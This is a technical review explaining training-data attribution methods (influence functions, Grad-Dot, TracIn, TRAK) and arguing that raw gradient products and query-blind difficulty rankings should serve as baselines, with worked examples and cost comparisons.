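# Raw gradient products and hard-example rankings as baselines for training-data attribution

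## What attribution scores claim and why they need baselines

Training-data attribution scores each example in a model's training set by how much it affects the model's behaviour on a query, which is one input and its target output. People use the scores to find mislabelled examples, pick data for further training, or learn why a model gave the answer it did. Most of the leading methods need a lot of computation because they try to account for the shape of the loss around the trained model or for the course that training took. Such a method is hard to justify if it can't beat two simpler rankings that need far less computation, which makes those rankings natural baselines. One multiplies the gradient of the loss on the query directly by the gradient on a training example. The other ignores the query and sorts the training set by how hard each example is for the model.

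### Losses, gradients and the missing example

A neural network computes its output from an input and its parameters $\theta$, a long list of numbers. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss $L$, which measures how far the output is from the target. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

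The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, takes many small steps against the gradient, and the learning rate sets their size. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes curvature, or how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Near a minimum, a small move in a direction of high curvature raises the loss more than a long move in a flat direction. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and working with a matrix that large accounts for most of the computational burden in this field.

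An attribution score is a prediction about an experiment. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, framed it as a counterfactual: how would the model's predictions change if it had never had this training point? The direct way to find out is to delete the example $z$, retrain, and compare the losses on the query $q$:

$$\Delta(q,z) = L(q,\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\theta)$$

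Here $\theta_{-z}$ stands for the parameters after training without $z$. A positive difference means the example was helping. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives a simple case. The data follow the line $y = 2x$, except for one stray point at $x = 5$, $y = 1.2$. A least-squares line fitted to all the points predicts every training value badly. Without the stray point, the fit recovers the original line, so that single example accounts for nearly all of the error.

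Retraining once per example is infeasible for large models and laborious even for small ones. In *dattri*, a software library and benchmark for attribution, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained 5,000 models for each of two small digit classifiers with 5,000 training images to get exact answers. Gradient-based scorers estimate the answer from one trained model or a handful.

### The common form of a score

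Many of these scorers share one formula. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, derive it by asking how the parameters respond to a slight increase in the weight of one training example. With the sign chosen so that a positive score marks a helpful example, it reads

$$s(q,z) = g_q^\top R\, g_z$$

where $g_q$ is the gradient of the loss on the query and $g_z$ the gradient of the loss on the training example. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient gives the push that the example exerts on the parameters, the response matrix $R$ turns that push into the movement that results, and the product with the query gradient converts the movement into a change in the query's loss.

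If $R$ is the identity matrix, every direction responds equally and the score is the inner product $g_q^\top g_z$, known as Grad-Dot. It corresponds to a single small training step on the example. Dividing by the lengths of both gradients gives Grad-Cos, which depends only on the angle between them.

In Koh and Liang's influence function, $R$ is the inverse of the Hessian $H$ of the average training loss. They describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points. An example moves the parameters only a little in directions that strongly affect the loss on many other examples, and much further in directions that barely affect it.

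A model with two parameters shows how curvature can change a ranking. Let the curvature be 10 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second, and let the query gradient be (1, 1). Example A has gradient (2, 0) and example B has gradient (0, 1). Grad-Dot gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The influence function divides each direction by its curvature, so A drops to 0.2 and B rises to 10, which reverses the order. Researchers usually add a positive constant, called damping, to the diagonal of the Hessian before they invert it, because tiny curvatures would otherwise make the scores very large. Damping also brings the ranking closer to Grad-Dot's. With a damping of 20, A scores 0.067 and B scores 0.050, so A ranks first again. A heavily damped influence function can therefore produce much the same ranking as Grad-Dot while requiring far more computation.

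Including the inverse Hessian improves the score when the assumptions behind it hold. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then dropped the inverse Hessian from the score. Because pixel values are never negative, every training image with the query's label then scored as helpful and every other image as harmful. In fact, many images with the query's label were harmful. In a separate test using logistic regression on all ten digits, the full influence function closely matched the changes in loss after actual retraining.

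The derivation, however, assumes a strictly convex loss (one with a single bowl-shaped minimum) and a model that sits exactly at the bottom. Neural networks meet neither condition. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, call the link to retraining "tenuous" in that case. Inverting the Hessian of a large network outright is also impossible, so the scorers in current use each replace it with something more tractable:

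- EK-FAC, which Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, adds an approximate damped inverse Hessian to the plain product. It treats each layer separately, builds that layer's curvature from two small matrices, and then refits the curvature along each resulting direction.
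- TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, compresses the gradients by random projection and uses the inverse of their covariance as the response matrix. It also averages over several separately trained models.
- TracIn adds training history and no curvature. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, sum the plain product over saved checkpoints of the training run, each weighted by its learning rate.
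- SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues, adds both. It cuts the training run into segments, treats gradients and curvature as steady within each, and estimates how an example's push carries through the later steps; their experiments used six checkpoints.

These additions bring their own assumptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that TracIn may be less accurate because it relies on selected checkpoints. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists, as one of SOURCE's simplifications, the assumption that gradients and curvature are independent within a segment. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given addition is worthwhile.

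### Plausible examples are weak evidence

Papers on attribution often print the few training examples with the highest scores and let the reader judge them. Park and colleagues accept this as a sanity check but consider it subjective and unreliable. Suppose an image generator produces a skateboarder, and an attribution method returns eight training photographs of skateboarders. These look right, but an image-similarity search with no access to the generator would return much the same eight. And if the training set holds hundreds of similar photographs, deleting those eight may leave the generated picture unchanged.

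Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, ran this comparison on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps. Their baselines included ranking training images by visual similarity to the query, using the general-purpose image encoders CLIP and DINO. For a skateboarding query, every method put skateboarding scenes at the top. To test each method's rankings, they pooled its top 2% of the training set for each of 20 generated images, deleted the pooled images, retrained from scratch, and regenerated the 20 images from the same starting noise. They measured how reliably the resulting change in the generated images could be distinguished from the change after random deletion, on a scale where 0.5 means no better than random and 1 means perfect separation.

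On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, CLIP scored 0.613 and DINO 0.631, while TID, the study's own gradient method with a curvature correction, scored 0.835. The gap was wider on ArtBench-10, a set of artworks, where CLIP scored 0.590, DINO 0.567 and TID 0.889. The study concludes that agreement at the top of a ranking "is not by itself evidence of faithful attribution".

The different deletion counts do not explain the scores. CLIP's picks on CIFAR-10 came to only 13,025 distinct images, against 15,419 for TID, because the encoders often selected the same visually central images for different queries. A smaller deletion is harder to detect, but TIDE, a fast approximation of TID, still scored 0.784 when Liu and colleagues halved the quota to 1% per query, which caps the deletion at 10,000 images.

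The result is less clear on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, where the encoders scored 0.704 and 0.731. That is about level with two established gradient methods, D-TRAK (0.711) and DAS (0.733), but below TID's 0.783. Visual similarity does carry some information about influence, but readers cannot tell how much from the pictures. For a CIFAR-10 car query, D-TRAK's top picks included boats, aircraft and a dog, while the encoders retrieved mostly cars, yet D-TRAK beat both encoders on that dataset with a score of 0.671. This compares one query with an average over many, but it shows that odd-looking picks do not prove that a method is poor either.

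### The ladder of comparisons

A retraining test evaluates attributions with a number instead of a reader's judgment, and that number needs a baseline for comparison. Four rankings form a sequence in which each adds one ingredient to the one before it.

| Ranking | Depends on the query | Curvature or training history | What a gain over the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | No | No | (starting point) |
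| Query-blind ranking, for example by loss | No | No | Any effect of which examples go |
| Grad-Dot | Yes | No | Dependence on the query |
| Full scorer | Yes | Yes | The curvature or training-history term |

Random order serves as a baseline because deleting any data changes a model somewhat. In the diffusion experiments, deleting about a third of the training set at random lowered the similarity between original and regenerated images by 2 to 3%. Deleting the images CLIP picked from CIFAR-10 lowered it by 5.6%, which is less impressive compared with the random baseline.

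Published comparisons too often leave out a baseline that ranks training examples without using the query. Hard examples, whether rare, ambiguous or mislabelled, tend to have large gradients. For a fixed query, Grad-Dot ranks training examples by the length of their gradient times the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the query's, and the length is the same for every query. The influence function has a similar property. In Koh and Liang's logistic regression, one factor of the score grows with the training example's own loss. A scorer can therefore beat random order, perhaps by a wide margin, when it mostly picks out hard examples and its scores reflect little about the query. Only a comparison with a ranking that cannot depend on the query rules this out.

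A full scorer has to outperform Grad-Dot to justify its extra computation. Deng and colleagues' benchmark suggests that this benefit can be uncertain. They used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which correlates a method's predictions with the actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. For logistic regression, most versions of the influence function were graded much better than random, and Grad-Dot was graded better than random. For neural networks, Grad-Dot and the two best influence-function approximations fell into the same middle category, and explicit inversion of the Hessian did no better than random. Only TRAK did clearly better than the rest. These are coarse grades on small models, and TRAK's lead came with averaging over as many as 50 trained models. Comparing that version with Grad-Dot on a single model would mix the effect of averaging with the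 effect of the response matrix, so isolating the matrix's effect requires using the same models for both scorers.

Li and colleagues object to ranking these methods against each other because the methods estimate different quantities. Grad-Dot estimates the effect of one more training step, while the influence function estimates the effect of settling into a new minimum. Li and colleagues computed both effects accurately on a logistic regression, found that the two rankings were almost uncorrelated, and concluded that a fair test of a method's accuracy should use the quantity it was built to estimate. This is right for testing how well a method approximates that quantity. But someone who wants to know what the model would do without certain examples needs scores that predict that outcome, and a method can fail at this by estimating a different quantity as well as by approximating poorly.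 If Grad-Dot predicts the outcome of retraining as well as the influence function does, it is the better tool because it takes less compute.

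## Computing the raw gradient product

Grad-Dot estimates how much one small training step on an example would lower the loss on the query. Computing it requires only the kind of gradients used in training.

### From one training step to a score

Suppose gradient descent takes one more step from the trained parameters $\theta$, using a single training example $z$ and a learning rate $\eta$. The parameters become

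$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_z$$

A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line over short distances, gives the query's loss after the step:

$$L(q,\theta') \approx L(q,\theta) - \eta\, g_q^\top g_z$$

The step therefore lowers the query's loss by about $\eta\, g_q^\top g_z$. Grad-Dot omits the learning rate because it is the same for every example and doesn't affect the ranking. An example with a positive score is helpful, because the step reduces the query's loss, and one with a negative score is harmful. Garima and colleagues call these proponents and opponents.

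Published formulas differ in sign. Li and colleagues count an increase in the measured behaviour as positive influence, so their product has a minus sign when that behaviour is the query's loss. Scoring a training example against itself is a quick way to check which sign an implementation uses, because the raw product is then the squared length of the example's gradient, which can't be negative.

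The expansion leaves out terms that grow with the square of the learning rate. Garima and colleagues measured the resulting error on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. For each training step, they compared the predicted change in loss on 100 test images with the actual change, and found a correlation of 0.978. They had lowered the learning rate for this dataset, which makes the approximation more accurate. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter, so the Grad-Dot formula would have to change to match the steps they take.

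If TracIn uses only the final checkpoint, its sum has a single term and ranks the examples exactly as Grad-Dot does. In TracIn's idealised form, where each training step uses one example, the scores of all training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss over training. Scores from the final checkpoint alone don't have this property, because they describe a hypothetical next step rather than the steps that produced the model. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, therefore derive Grad-Dot as an estimate of what a little further training would do with and without the example.

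### Outputs, labels and errors

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2019) is usually credited as the earliest work to use the score, though it used gradients of the network's output rather than of the loss. The researchers were studying a network that aligned satellite photographs with maps of buildings. Although the network had learned from badly aligned pairs, its median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5 after three rounds of training and realignment. They proposed that the network averages out the label errors of similar inputs, and to test this they needed a measure of which inputs the network treats as similar.

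They asked how much a change in the output for one input, $x$, would alter the output for another, $x'$. For a network $f$ with a single output, a parameter change along the gradient that raises $f(x)$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes $f(x')$ by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla f(x')^\top \nabla f(x)}{\lVert \nabla f(x)\rVert^2}$$

This quantity depends on which input comes first, so they also defined two symmetric versions, the plain inner product of the output gradients and their cosine. They deliberately avoided loss gradients because these depend on the training criterion as well as the network, and because when labels are noisy, the errors that remain at the end of training are largely label noise and point in random directions.

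In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) applied the dot product and cosine similarity to loss gradients, calling them Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos. Loss gradients depend on labels, so two identical images with different labels can have loss gradients that point in opposite directions, even though their output gradients are identical. Training on one image can then lower the loss on a query while training on the other raises it.

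Li and colleagues' decomposition shows exactly what the loss adds. Let $J_x$ be the Jacobian for input $x$, a matrix that holds the derivative of every output with respect to every parameter. Let $s_q$ and $s_z$ be the derivatives of the query's loss and the training example's loss with respect to the model's outputs. By the chain rule,

$$g_q^\top g_z = s_q^\top K(q,z)\, s_z, \qquad K(q,z) = J_q J_z^\top$$

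The kernel $K$ measures how much the outputs for the two inputs depend on the same parameters. It does not use labels, and for a network with one output it equals the inner product used by Charpiat and colleagues. They showed that in a simple network without shared weights, the kernel sums the neuron activations that the two inputs have in common, each weighted by its effect on the two outputs.

The vectors $s_q$ and $s_z$ are error signals. For a classifier with the usual log loss, the error signal is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct label. In a two-class model, an example whose correct label has probability 0.99 has the error signal (−0.01, 0.01). One whose correct label has probability 0.1 has the signal (−0.9, 0.9), which is 90 times as long. With the same kernel, the second example's score is therefore 90 times as large in absolute value.

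### Gradient length and the cosine

Splitting the product into lengths and an angle gives

$$g_q^\top g_z = \lVert g_q\rVert\,\lVert g_z\rVert\,\cos(g_q, g_z)$$

The product varies between training examples only with the gradient's length and its cosine with the query's gradient, and the length can easily outweigh the cosine. If one example's gradient is 20 times as long as another's, it ranks higher as long as its cosine is above 0.05, even if the other gradient points in exactly the query's direction.

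Hanawa and colleagues saw this in a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Grad-Dot chose its top examples almost entirely from the very few training images with extremely long gradients, and the same images kept coming up for queries of different classes. The influence function behaved the same way. It is also an inner product, between gradients rescaled by the inverse square root of the Hessian, and the rescaled gradients had outliers of their own. Garima and colleagues found the problem in a text classifier, where misclassified training examples appeared as strong proponents or opponents of many different queries. They filtered these examples out before looking for patterns in the lists.

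Grad-Cos removes the effect of gradient length completely. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) scales all gradients to unit length for this reason, after applying a curvature correction. This scaling suppresses outliers, but it also changes the ranking to favor examples that would change the query's loss most for a fixed change in overall loss. Grad-Cos can therefore rank an example first even if the model already fits it almost perfectly and a further training step on it would barely move the parameters.

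### How damping turns an influence function into Grad-Dot

Splitting the influence function into separate directions shows why damping moves its ranking towards Grad-Dot's. Let $\lambda$ be the damping and $h_i$ the curvature along the Hessian's $i$th principal direction, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the components of the query and training gradients along it. The damped score is

$$s_\lambda(q,z) = \sum_i \frac{a_i b_i}{h_i + \lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda\, s_\lambda(q,z) = \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{h_i+\lambda}\,a_i b_i$$

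As $\lambda$ grows, each fraction on the right approaches 1 and the sum approaches $\sum_i a_i b_i$, which is Grad-Dot. Multiplying all the scores by $\lambda$ doesn't change their order, so when $\lambda$ is large enough, any two examples with different Grad-Dot scores are in the same order as under Grad-Dot.

A direction keeps 91% of its Grad-Dot weight if the damping $\lambda$ is ten times its curvature, and 9% if the damping is a tenth of its curvature. A damped influence function thus treats all directions whose curvature is much smaller than $\lambda$ alike, as Grad-Dot does, and differs only in shrinking the directions with higher curvature. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) describes damping as a soft limit on the contribution of low-curvature components.

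*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) explains that damping is equivalent to a penalty on the distance between the new parameters and the old ones, and that its effect resembles stopping gradient descent early. When the penalty is very large, the parameters take only a single small step along the gradient, which is the step that defines Grad-Dot.

### Four examples worked by hand

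A linear model with two parameters and four training examples is small enough that we can compare every score with exact retraining. The loss is $\tfrac12 r^2$, where the residual $r$ is the prediction minus the target. An example's gradient is its residual times its features.

| Example | Features | Residual | Gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.125 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 2) | 0.5 |
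| C | (0, 1) | −2 | (0, −2) | 2 |
| D | (1, 0) | −1.5 | (−1.5, 0) | 1.125 |

The four gradients sum to zero, so the model is at the minimum of its training loss. For example, targets of −0.5, −1, 2 and 1.5 produce these residuals and make both fitted parameters zero. The query has features (1, 0), target −1 and residual 1, so its gradient is (1, 0) and its loss is 0.5.

One step on B with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the first parameter by 0.1 and reduces the query's residual to 0.9. The query's loss falls by 0.095, close to the 0.1 that Grad-Dot predicts. With a learning rate of 1, Grad-Dot predicts a fall of 1, but the loss falls by only 0.5 because the step is too large for a linear approximation to be accurate.

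The Hessian of the summed training loss and its inverse are

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2\\ 2 & 5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{11}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -2\\ -2 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

The influence function multiplies each training gradient by $H^{-1}g_q = (5, -2)/11$. The last row of the next table gives the actual rise in the query's loss after deleting one example and refitting the model.

| Ranking | A | B | C | D | Order |
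|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.125 | C, D, B, A |
| Grad-Dot | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | B, A, C, D |
| Grad-Cos | 1 | 0.447 | 0 | −1 | A, B, C, D |
| Influence function, undamped | 0.227 | 0.091 | 0.364 | −0.682 | C, A, B, D |
| Exact refit | 0.503 | 0.625 | 0.625 | −0.469 | B and C tied, A, D |

Grad-Dot and the influence function each identify one of the two most helpful examples and rank the other below A. Grad-Dot misranks C, which it scores at zero because a step on C changes only the second parameter, which the query's prediction does not use. In a full refit, however, the two parameters depend on each other through B. When C is deleted, the second parameter falls by 0.75 and the first rises by 0.5 to compensate in the fit to B, which worsens the query's prediction. The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian capture this dependence, but Grad-Dot does not use the Hessian.

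The influence function underestimates B's effect because its Hessian includes the curvature that B contributes, which deleting B removes. For linear regression, dividing each score by one minus the example's leverage corrects this exactly. The leverage is $x^\top H^{-1}x$, where $x$ is the example's feature vector. B's leverage is 9/11, so its score rises from 0.091 to 0.5. C's corrected score is also 0.5, and A's is 0.417. These corrected scores are the true changes in the query's prediction, and adding half the square of each gives the changes in loss in the table. The error is unusually large in this example because the average leverage, which equals the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, is one half.

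Grad-Cos ranks A first because A's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the query's, although A has the smallest residual of the four examples. The ranking by loss places D second because D has a large error, even though deleting D would improve the query's prediction. Loss has no sign, so it can't distinguish examples that help the prediction from those that hurt it. The ranking by loss would also be the same for a different query.

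No amount of damping makes the influence function's order match that of the exact refit, which puts A third. With damping $\lambda$, the scores of A, B and C are $2.5+0.5\lambda$, $1+\lambda$ and 4, all divided by the same positive number. The three scores are equal at $\lambda = 3$. The order is C, A, B below that value and B, A, C above it, so A is never third. At $\lambda = 100$, the damped scores multiplied by 100 are 0.486, 0.934, 0.037 and −1.457, already close to Grad-Dot's values.

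The critical value of 3 applies to the Hessian of the summed loss. The Hessian of the average loss is a quarter as large, so the order reverses at 0.75. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) warns that its own damping values assume an average, while those in TRAK's public code assume a sum. With 50,000 training examples, the same damping value would be 50,000 times stronger under the average convention than under the sum.

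Deleting two examples at once has effects that do not follow from the single deletions. Deleting B and C, the two most helpful examples individually, raises the query's loss by 0.625. Deleting A and B, Grad-Dot's top two, raises it by 2.625, as does deleting A and C, the influence function's top two. In both cases, no remaining example counteracts D, so D alone determines the first parameter. Deleting C and D, the two examples with the highest loss, lowers the query's loss by 0.375.

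### Layers and token counts

A gradient covers every layer of the network, and the full inner product is the sum of the inner products for each layer. Many implementations leave out layers to save computation. Garima and colleagues used only the final layer on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs.

Fully connected layers also allow a shortcut. The gradient of such a layer's weights is the outer product of the layer's input $u$ and the error signal $\delta$ at its output, so the layer's contribution to Grad-Dot is $(\delta_q^\top\delta_z)(u_q^\top u_z)$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, two dot products of length 4,096 replace one of length 16.8 million. In a language model, the gradient is the sum of these outer products over the tokens of a text, so the shortcut needs two dot products for every combination of a query token and a training token.

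The choice of layers can matter a lot. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, corrupted the training data of eight language-understanding tasks, fine-tuned four language models, and scored the training examples against a validation set using one group of layers at a time. They then removed the lowest-scoring 30% and retrained. The scorer they call TracIn uses a single checkpoint, so it is Grad-Dot. It did best with the first eight layers of Mistral 7B, a middle group in Qwen-2.5 1.5B, and the word embeddings in RoBERTa-Large, the smallest of the four models. Across all scorers on Mistral, the best layers gave accuracies 10 to 15% higher than the worst, usually the classification head at the output. On Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of scorer and layers beat random removal.

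Part of the head's weakness came from averaging, which lets a few very large scores outweigh all the others. When each validation example instead voted for training examples to remove, Grad-Dot on Mistral's classification head rose from twelfth place to joint first. These experiments tested how well the scores detect corrupted data for a whole validation set, not how well they predict effects on one query, so they do not establish which layer is best for attribution. Including every layer that training updated is the more neutral choice, and a curvature-based scorer in the same comparison should use the same layers.

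For language models, an example's loss can be either the sum or the average of its token losses. The sum's gradient is the average's gradient multiplied by the number of tokens, so switching from the average to the sum multiplies a 1,000-token document's score by 1,000 and a 50-token document's by 50. This can reorder the ranking. Influence function scores change in the same way if the Hessian stays fixed. Grad-Cos scores don't change, because normalisation cancels any constant that multiplies an example's gradient. It makes sense to match the weighting used in training. If the training loss averaged over all tokens in a batch, long documents had more weight, and the sum reproduces that.

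### Random projection

Full gradients are too large to store for many examples, so most implementations compress them. The standard method multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $G$ with $d$ rows and as many columns as the model has parameters. If the entries are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$, the inner product of two compressed gradients equals the true product on average, and a larger $d$ reduces the noise. The query and the training examples must use the same matrix.

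When two gradients are nearly perpendicular, as most pairs are in a space with millions of dimensions, projecting them to $d$ dimensions gives their cosine a standard error of about $1/\sqrt d$. This is 0.026 for the 1,472 dimensions that Garima and colleagues used on ImageNet, and 0.011 for 8,192 dimensions. If the cosines of two examples differ by much less than this, their order is mostly due to chance.

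Grad-Dot is easier to compress than a curvature method. The usual justification for random projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that projection approximately preserves distances among $n$ vectors if $d$ grows with the logarithm of $n$. Going from a thousand examples to a million only doubles the required dimension. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lemma covers plain inner products but not scores that contain an inverse matrix. It proves that without damping, projection preserves influence scores only if $d$ is at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which in large networks is typically close to the number of training examples. With damping, $d$ has to grow with the effective dimension $\sum_i h_i/(h_i+\lambda)$, roughly the number of directions whose curvature exceeds the damping. Stronger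 damping brings an influence function closer to Grad-Dot and makes it easier to compress, because the effective dimension falls.

In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) investigated why, in earlier results, TRAK's agreement with retraining fell as its projections grew larger. They found that the damping had been too weak for the larger projections, and that once it was tuned, more dimensions gave better scores. Grad-Dot doesn't invert a matrix, so it needs no damping, and extra dimensions only make it more precise.

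### Which checkpoint

The final checkpoint can be a poor choice, though for a downloaded model it's often the only one available. Once training has converged, the loss gradients are tiny, and Garima and colleagues caution that scores from the final model alone may be noisy. On their digit classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step influence scores better than the last checkpoint did.

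The choice of checkpoint also affects which examples rank highly. In a search for mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, the epoch-30 checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while the epoch-150 checkpoint ranked more mislabelled trucks there, probably because the model learned the classes at different times. Wang and colleagues found that later checkpoints sometimes lowered a scorer's agreement with retraining, and they could not explain why. Epoch 5 was the best choice for a digit classifier but a poor one for a larger image network.

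Vitel and Chhabra used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which worked better in their tests than the checkpoint from the last epoch or the one with the highest accuracy. Rules like this have the advantage that researchers can set them before seeing any attribution results. Summing the gradient products over several checkpoints gives TracIn, which should count as a separate method because it uses training history.

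### Storage and compute

Every gradient-based scorer needs a separate gradient for each training example, whereas ordinary training code keeps only the average over a batch. Computing these separate gradients takes about as much arithmetic as one pass through the training data, but runs less efficiently. If there are only a few queries, the program doesn't need to store the training gradients. It computes the query gradients first and holds them in memory. Then it computes each training gradient, takes its dot product with every query gradient, and discards it.

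Saving the gradients avoids repeating the pass for later queries. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) report in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that one uncompressed half-precision gradient takes 162 MB for GPT-2, 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters and 62.4 GB for one with 32 billion. A million GPT-2 gradients would therefore take 162 TB. Projecting each gradient to 4,096 numbers reduces it to 8 KB, so a million fit in about 8 GB. Scoring a new query then requires computing its gradient, projecting it and searching the saved gradients for the largest inner products. Standard nearest-neighbour software does this search quickly.

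How much computation Grad-Dot avoids depends on the curvature method it is compared with. Conjugate gradients, an iterative way to apply the inverse Hessian without forming it, has to solve a new linear system for each query gradient, and each iteration involves further passes over data. EK-FAC does most of its extra work once, when it fits the curvature of each layer, and the correction then adds little computation per example. On the 32-billion-parameter model, Heo and colleagues needed 0.247 seconds per example to compute, correct, compress and save a gradient on one NVIDIA B200 processor, compared with 0.278 seconds for LoGra, an existing compression method. At 0.247 seconds each, a million examples take about 69 hours. Grad-Dot would avoid only a small part of that time because it also has to compute the gradients.

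The correction needs extra shared storage. Each layer's compression matrix took up about 1 GB on the largest model, and fitting these matrices took 18.4 minutes. The matrices compressed the gradients to 115.6 KB per example.

Curvature methods also require choosing a damping value, which can take more compute than the scoring. In one test by Wang and colleagues, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled an influence function's agreement with retraining, and measuring that agreement took 50 retrained models. They propose a way to select the damping without retraining. Grad-Dot has no damping value, but its user still has to choose layers, a checkpoint and a projection size.

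Anyone who already runs a scorer like TRAK can get the Grad-Dot baseline with little extra computation. Such scorers save their projected gradients, and if these are gradients of the loss, leaving out the inverse matrix gives Grad-Dot with the same layers, checkpoint and projection. The compressed store of Heo and colleagues can't be used this way, because they apply the curvature correction before saving and then keep only the sign of each coordinate and one scale per layer. Computing Grad-Dot then requires a second pass over the training data.

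## Ranking training examples by difficulty without the query

The length of a training example's gradient affects its Grad-Dot score for every query. A query-blind ranking uses only properties like this, which don't depend on the query. Several measures of difficulty can produce such a ranking, and they differ in how much compute they need and which examples they rank highest.

### The measures and what they cost

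In the table below, $\theta_t$ is a checkpoint, $p_t$ is the list of class probabilities the model predicts at that checkpoint, and $y$ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over training runs that start from different random parameters.

| Ranking | Formula | Work per training example | Checkpoints and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | $L(z,\theta)$ | One forward pass | One checkpoint |
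| Average loss | $\frac1k\sum_{i} L(z,\theta_i)$ | $k$ forward passes | $k$ checkpoints |
| Gradient length | $\lVert g_z\rVert$ | Forward and backward pass | One checkpoint |
| GraNd | $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_z(\theta_t)\rVert$ | Forward and backward pass per run | One early checkpoint from each of several runs |
| EL2N | $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_t-y\rVert$ | Forward pass per run | One early checkpoint from each of several runs |
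| Forgetting count | Number of changes from right to wrong | Almost none during training | A log of at least one whole run |
| Self-influence | $g_z^\top R\,g_z$ | A gradient, plus the cost of $R$ | One checkpoint, or several for TracIn |
| Mean attribution | $\bar g^\top R\,g_z$ | Same as scoring one query | Same as the scorer |

Final loss takes the least compute of the difficulty scores because it needs no gradients. For a language model, the average loss per token is better than the sum, which would rank documents largely by length. Averaging the loss over checkpoints also identifies examples that the model fitted late in training.

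*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) introduced GraNd and EL2N to find examples that can be removed from a training set. EL2N approximates GraNd when the gradients of the model's different outputs are roughly perpendicular and have similar lengths across examples. In the paper's experiments, the approximation became accurate after a few epochs. With two classes, EL2N from a single checkpoint ranks examples in the same order as the loss, because both depend only on the probability of the correct class. With ten classes, the orders can differ. If the correct class has probability 0.1, the loss is 2.3 however the model distributes the other 0.9. EL2N is 1.27 if the model puts all of the 0.9 on one wrong class but 0.95 if it spreads it evenly over the nine wrong classes, so EL2N ranks confident mistakes above uncertain ones with the same loss.

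Paul and colleagues averaged both scores over ten runs and found that scores from a single network worked less well. With EL2N scores from early in training, they could discard half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. Ten runs of 20 epochs take as many epochs as one run of 200, so this baseline can require more computation than the attribution method it is meant to check. The original version of the paper also reported that GraNd worked before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, could not reproduce that result and identified a bug in the Flax library as the cause. The corrected paper withdraws the result.

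*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) introduced forgetting counts. An example's count is the number of times the model misclassifies it after classifying it correctly the previous time it appeared in a training batch. Examples that the model never learns go to the top of the ranking. Counting adds little to a training run, but nobody can recover the counts from a downloaded model. Counts from two runs with different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.89, which rose to 0.98 for totals over five runs each. The ranking is coarse at the easy end. On CIFAR-10, the network did not forget 15,628 of the 50,000 training images in any of five runs, so those images all tie at zero.

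Self-influence is the score an example receives as its own query. For Grad-Dot it is the squared gradient length, which gives the same ranking as the length itself. TracIn sums the squared lengths over checkpoints, weighted by learning rate. For the influence function it is $g_z^\top H^{-1}g_z$, which in linear regression equals the squared residual times the leverage. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) applies this last form to models that predict from labelled table rows in their input. It does so by fitting a regularised linear regression to the model's internal representations of those rows.

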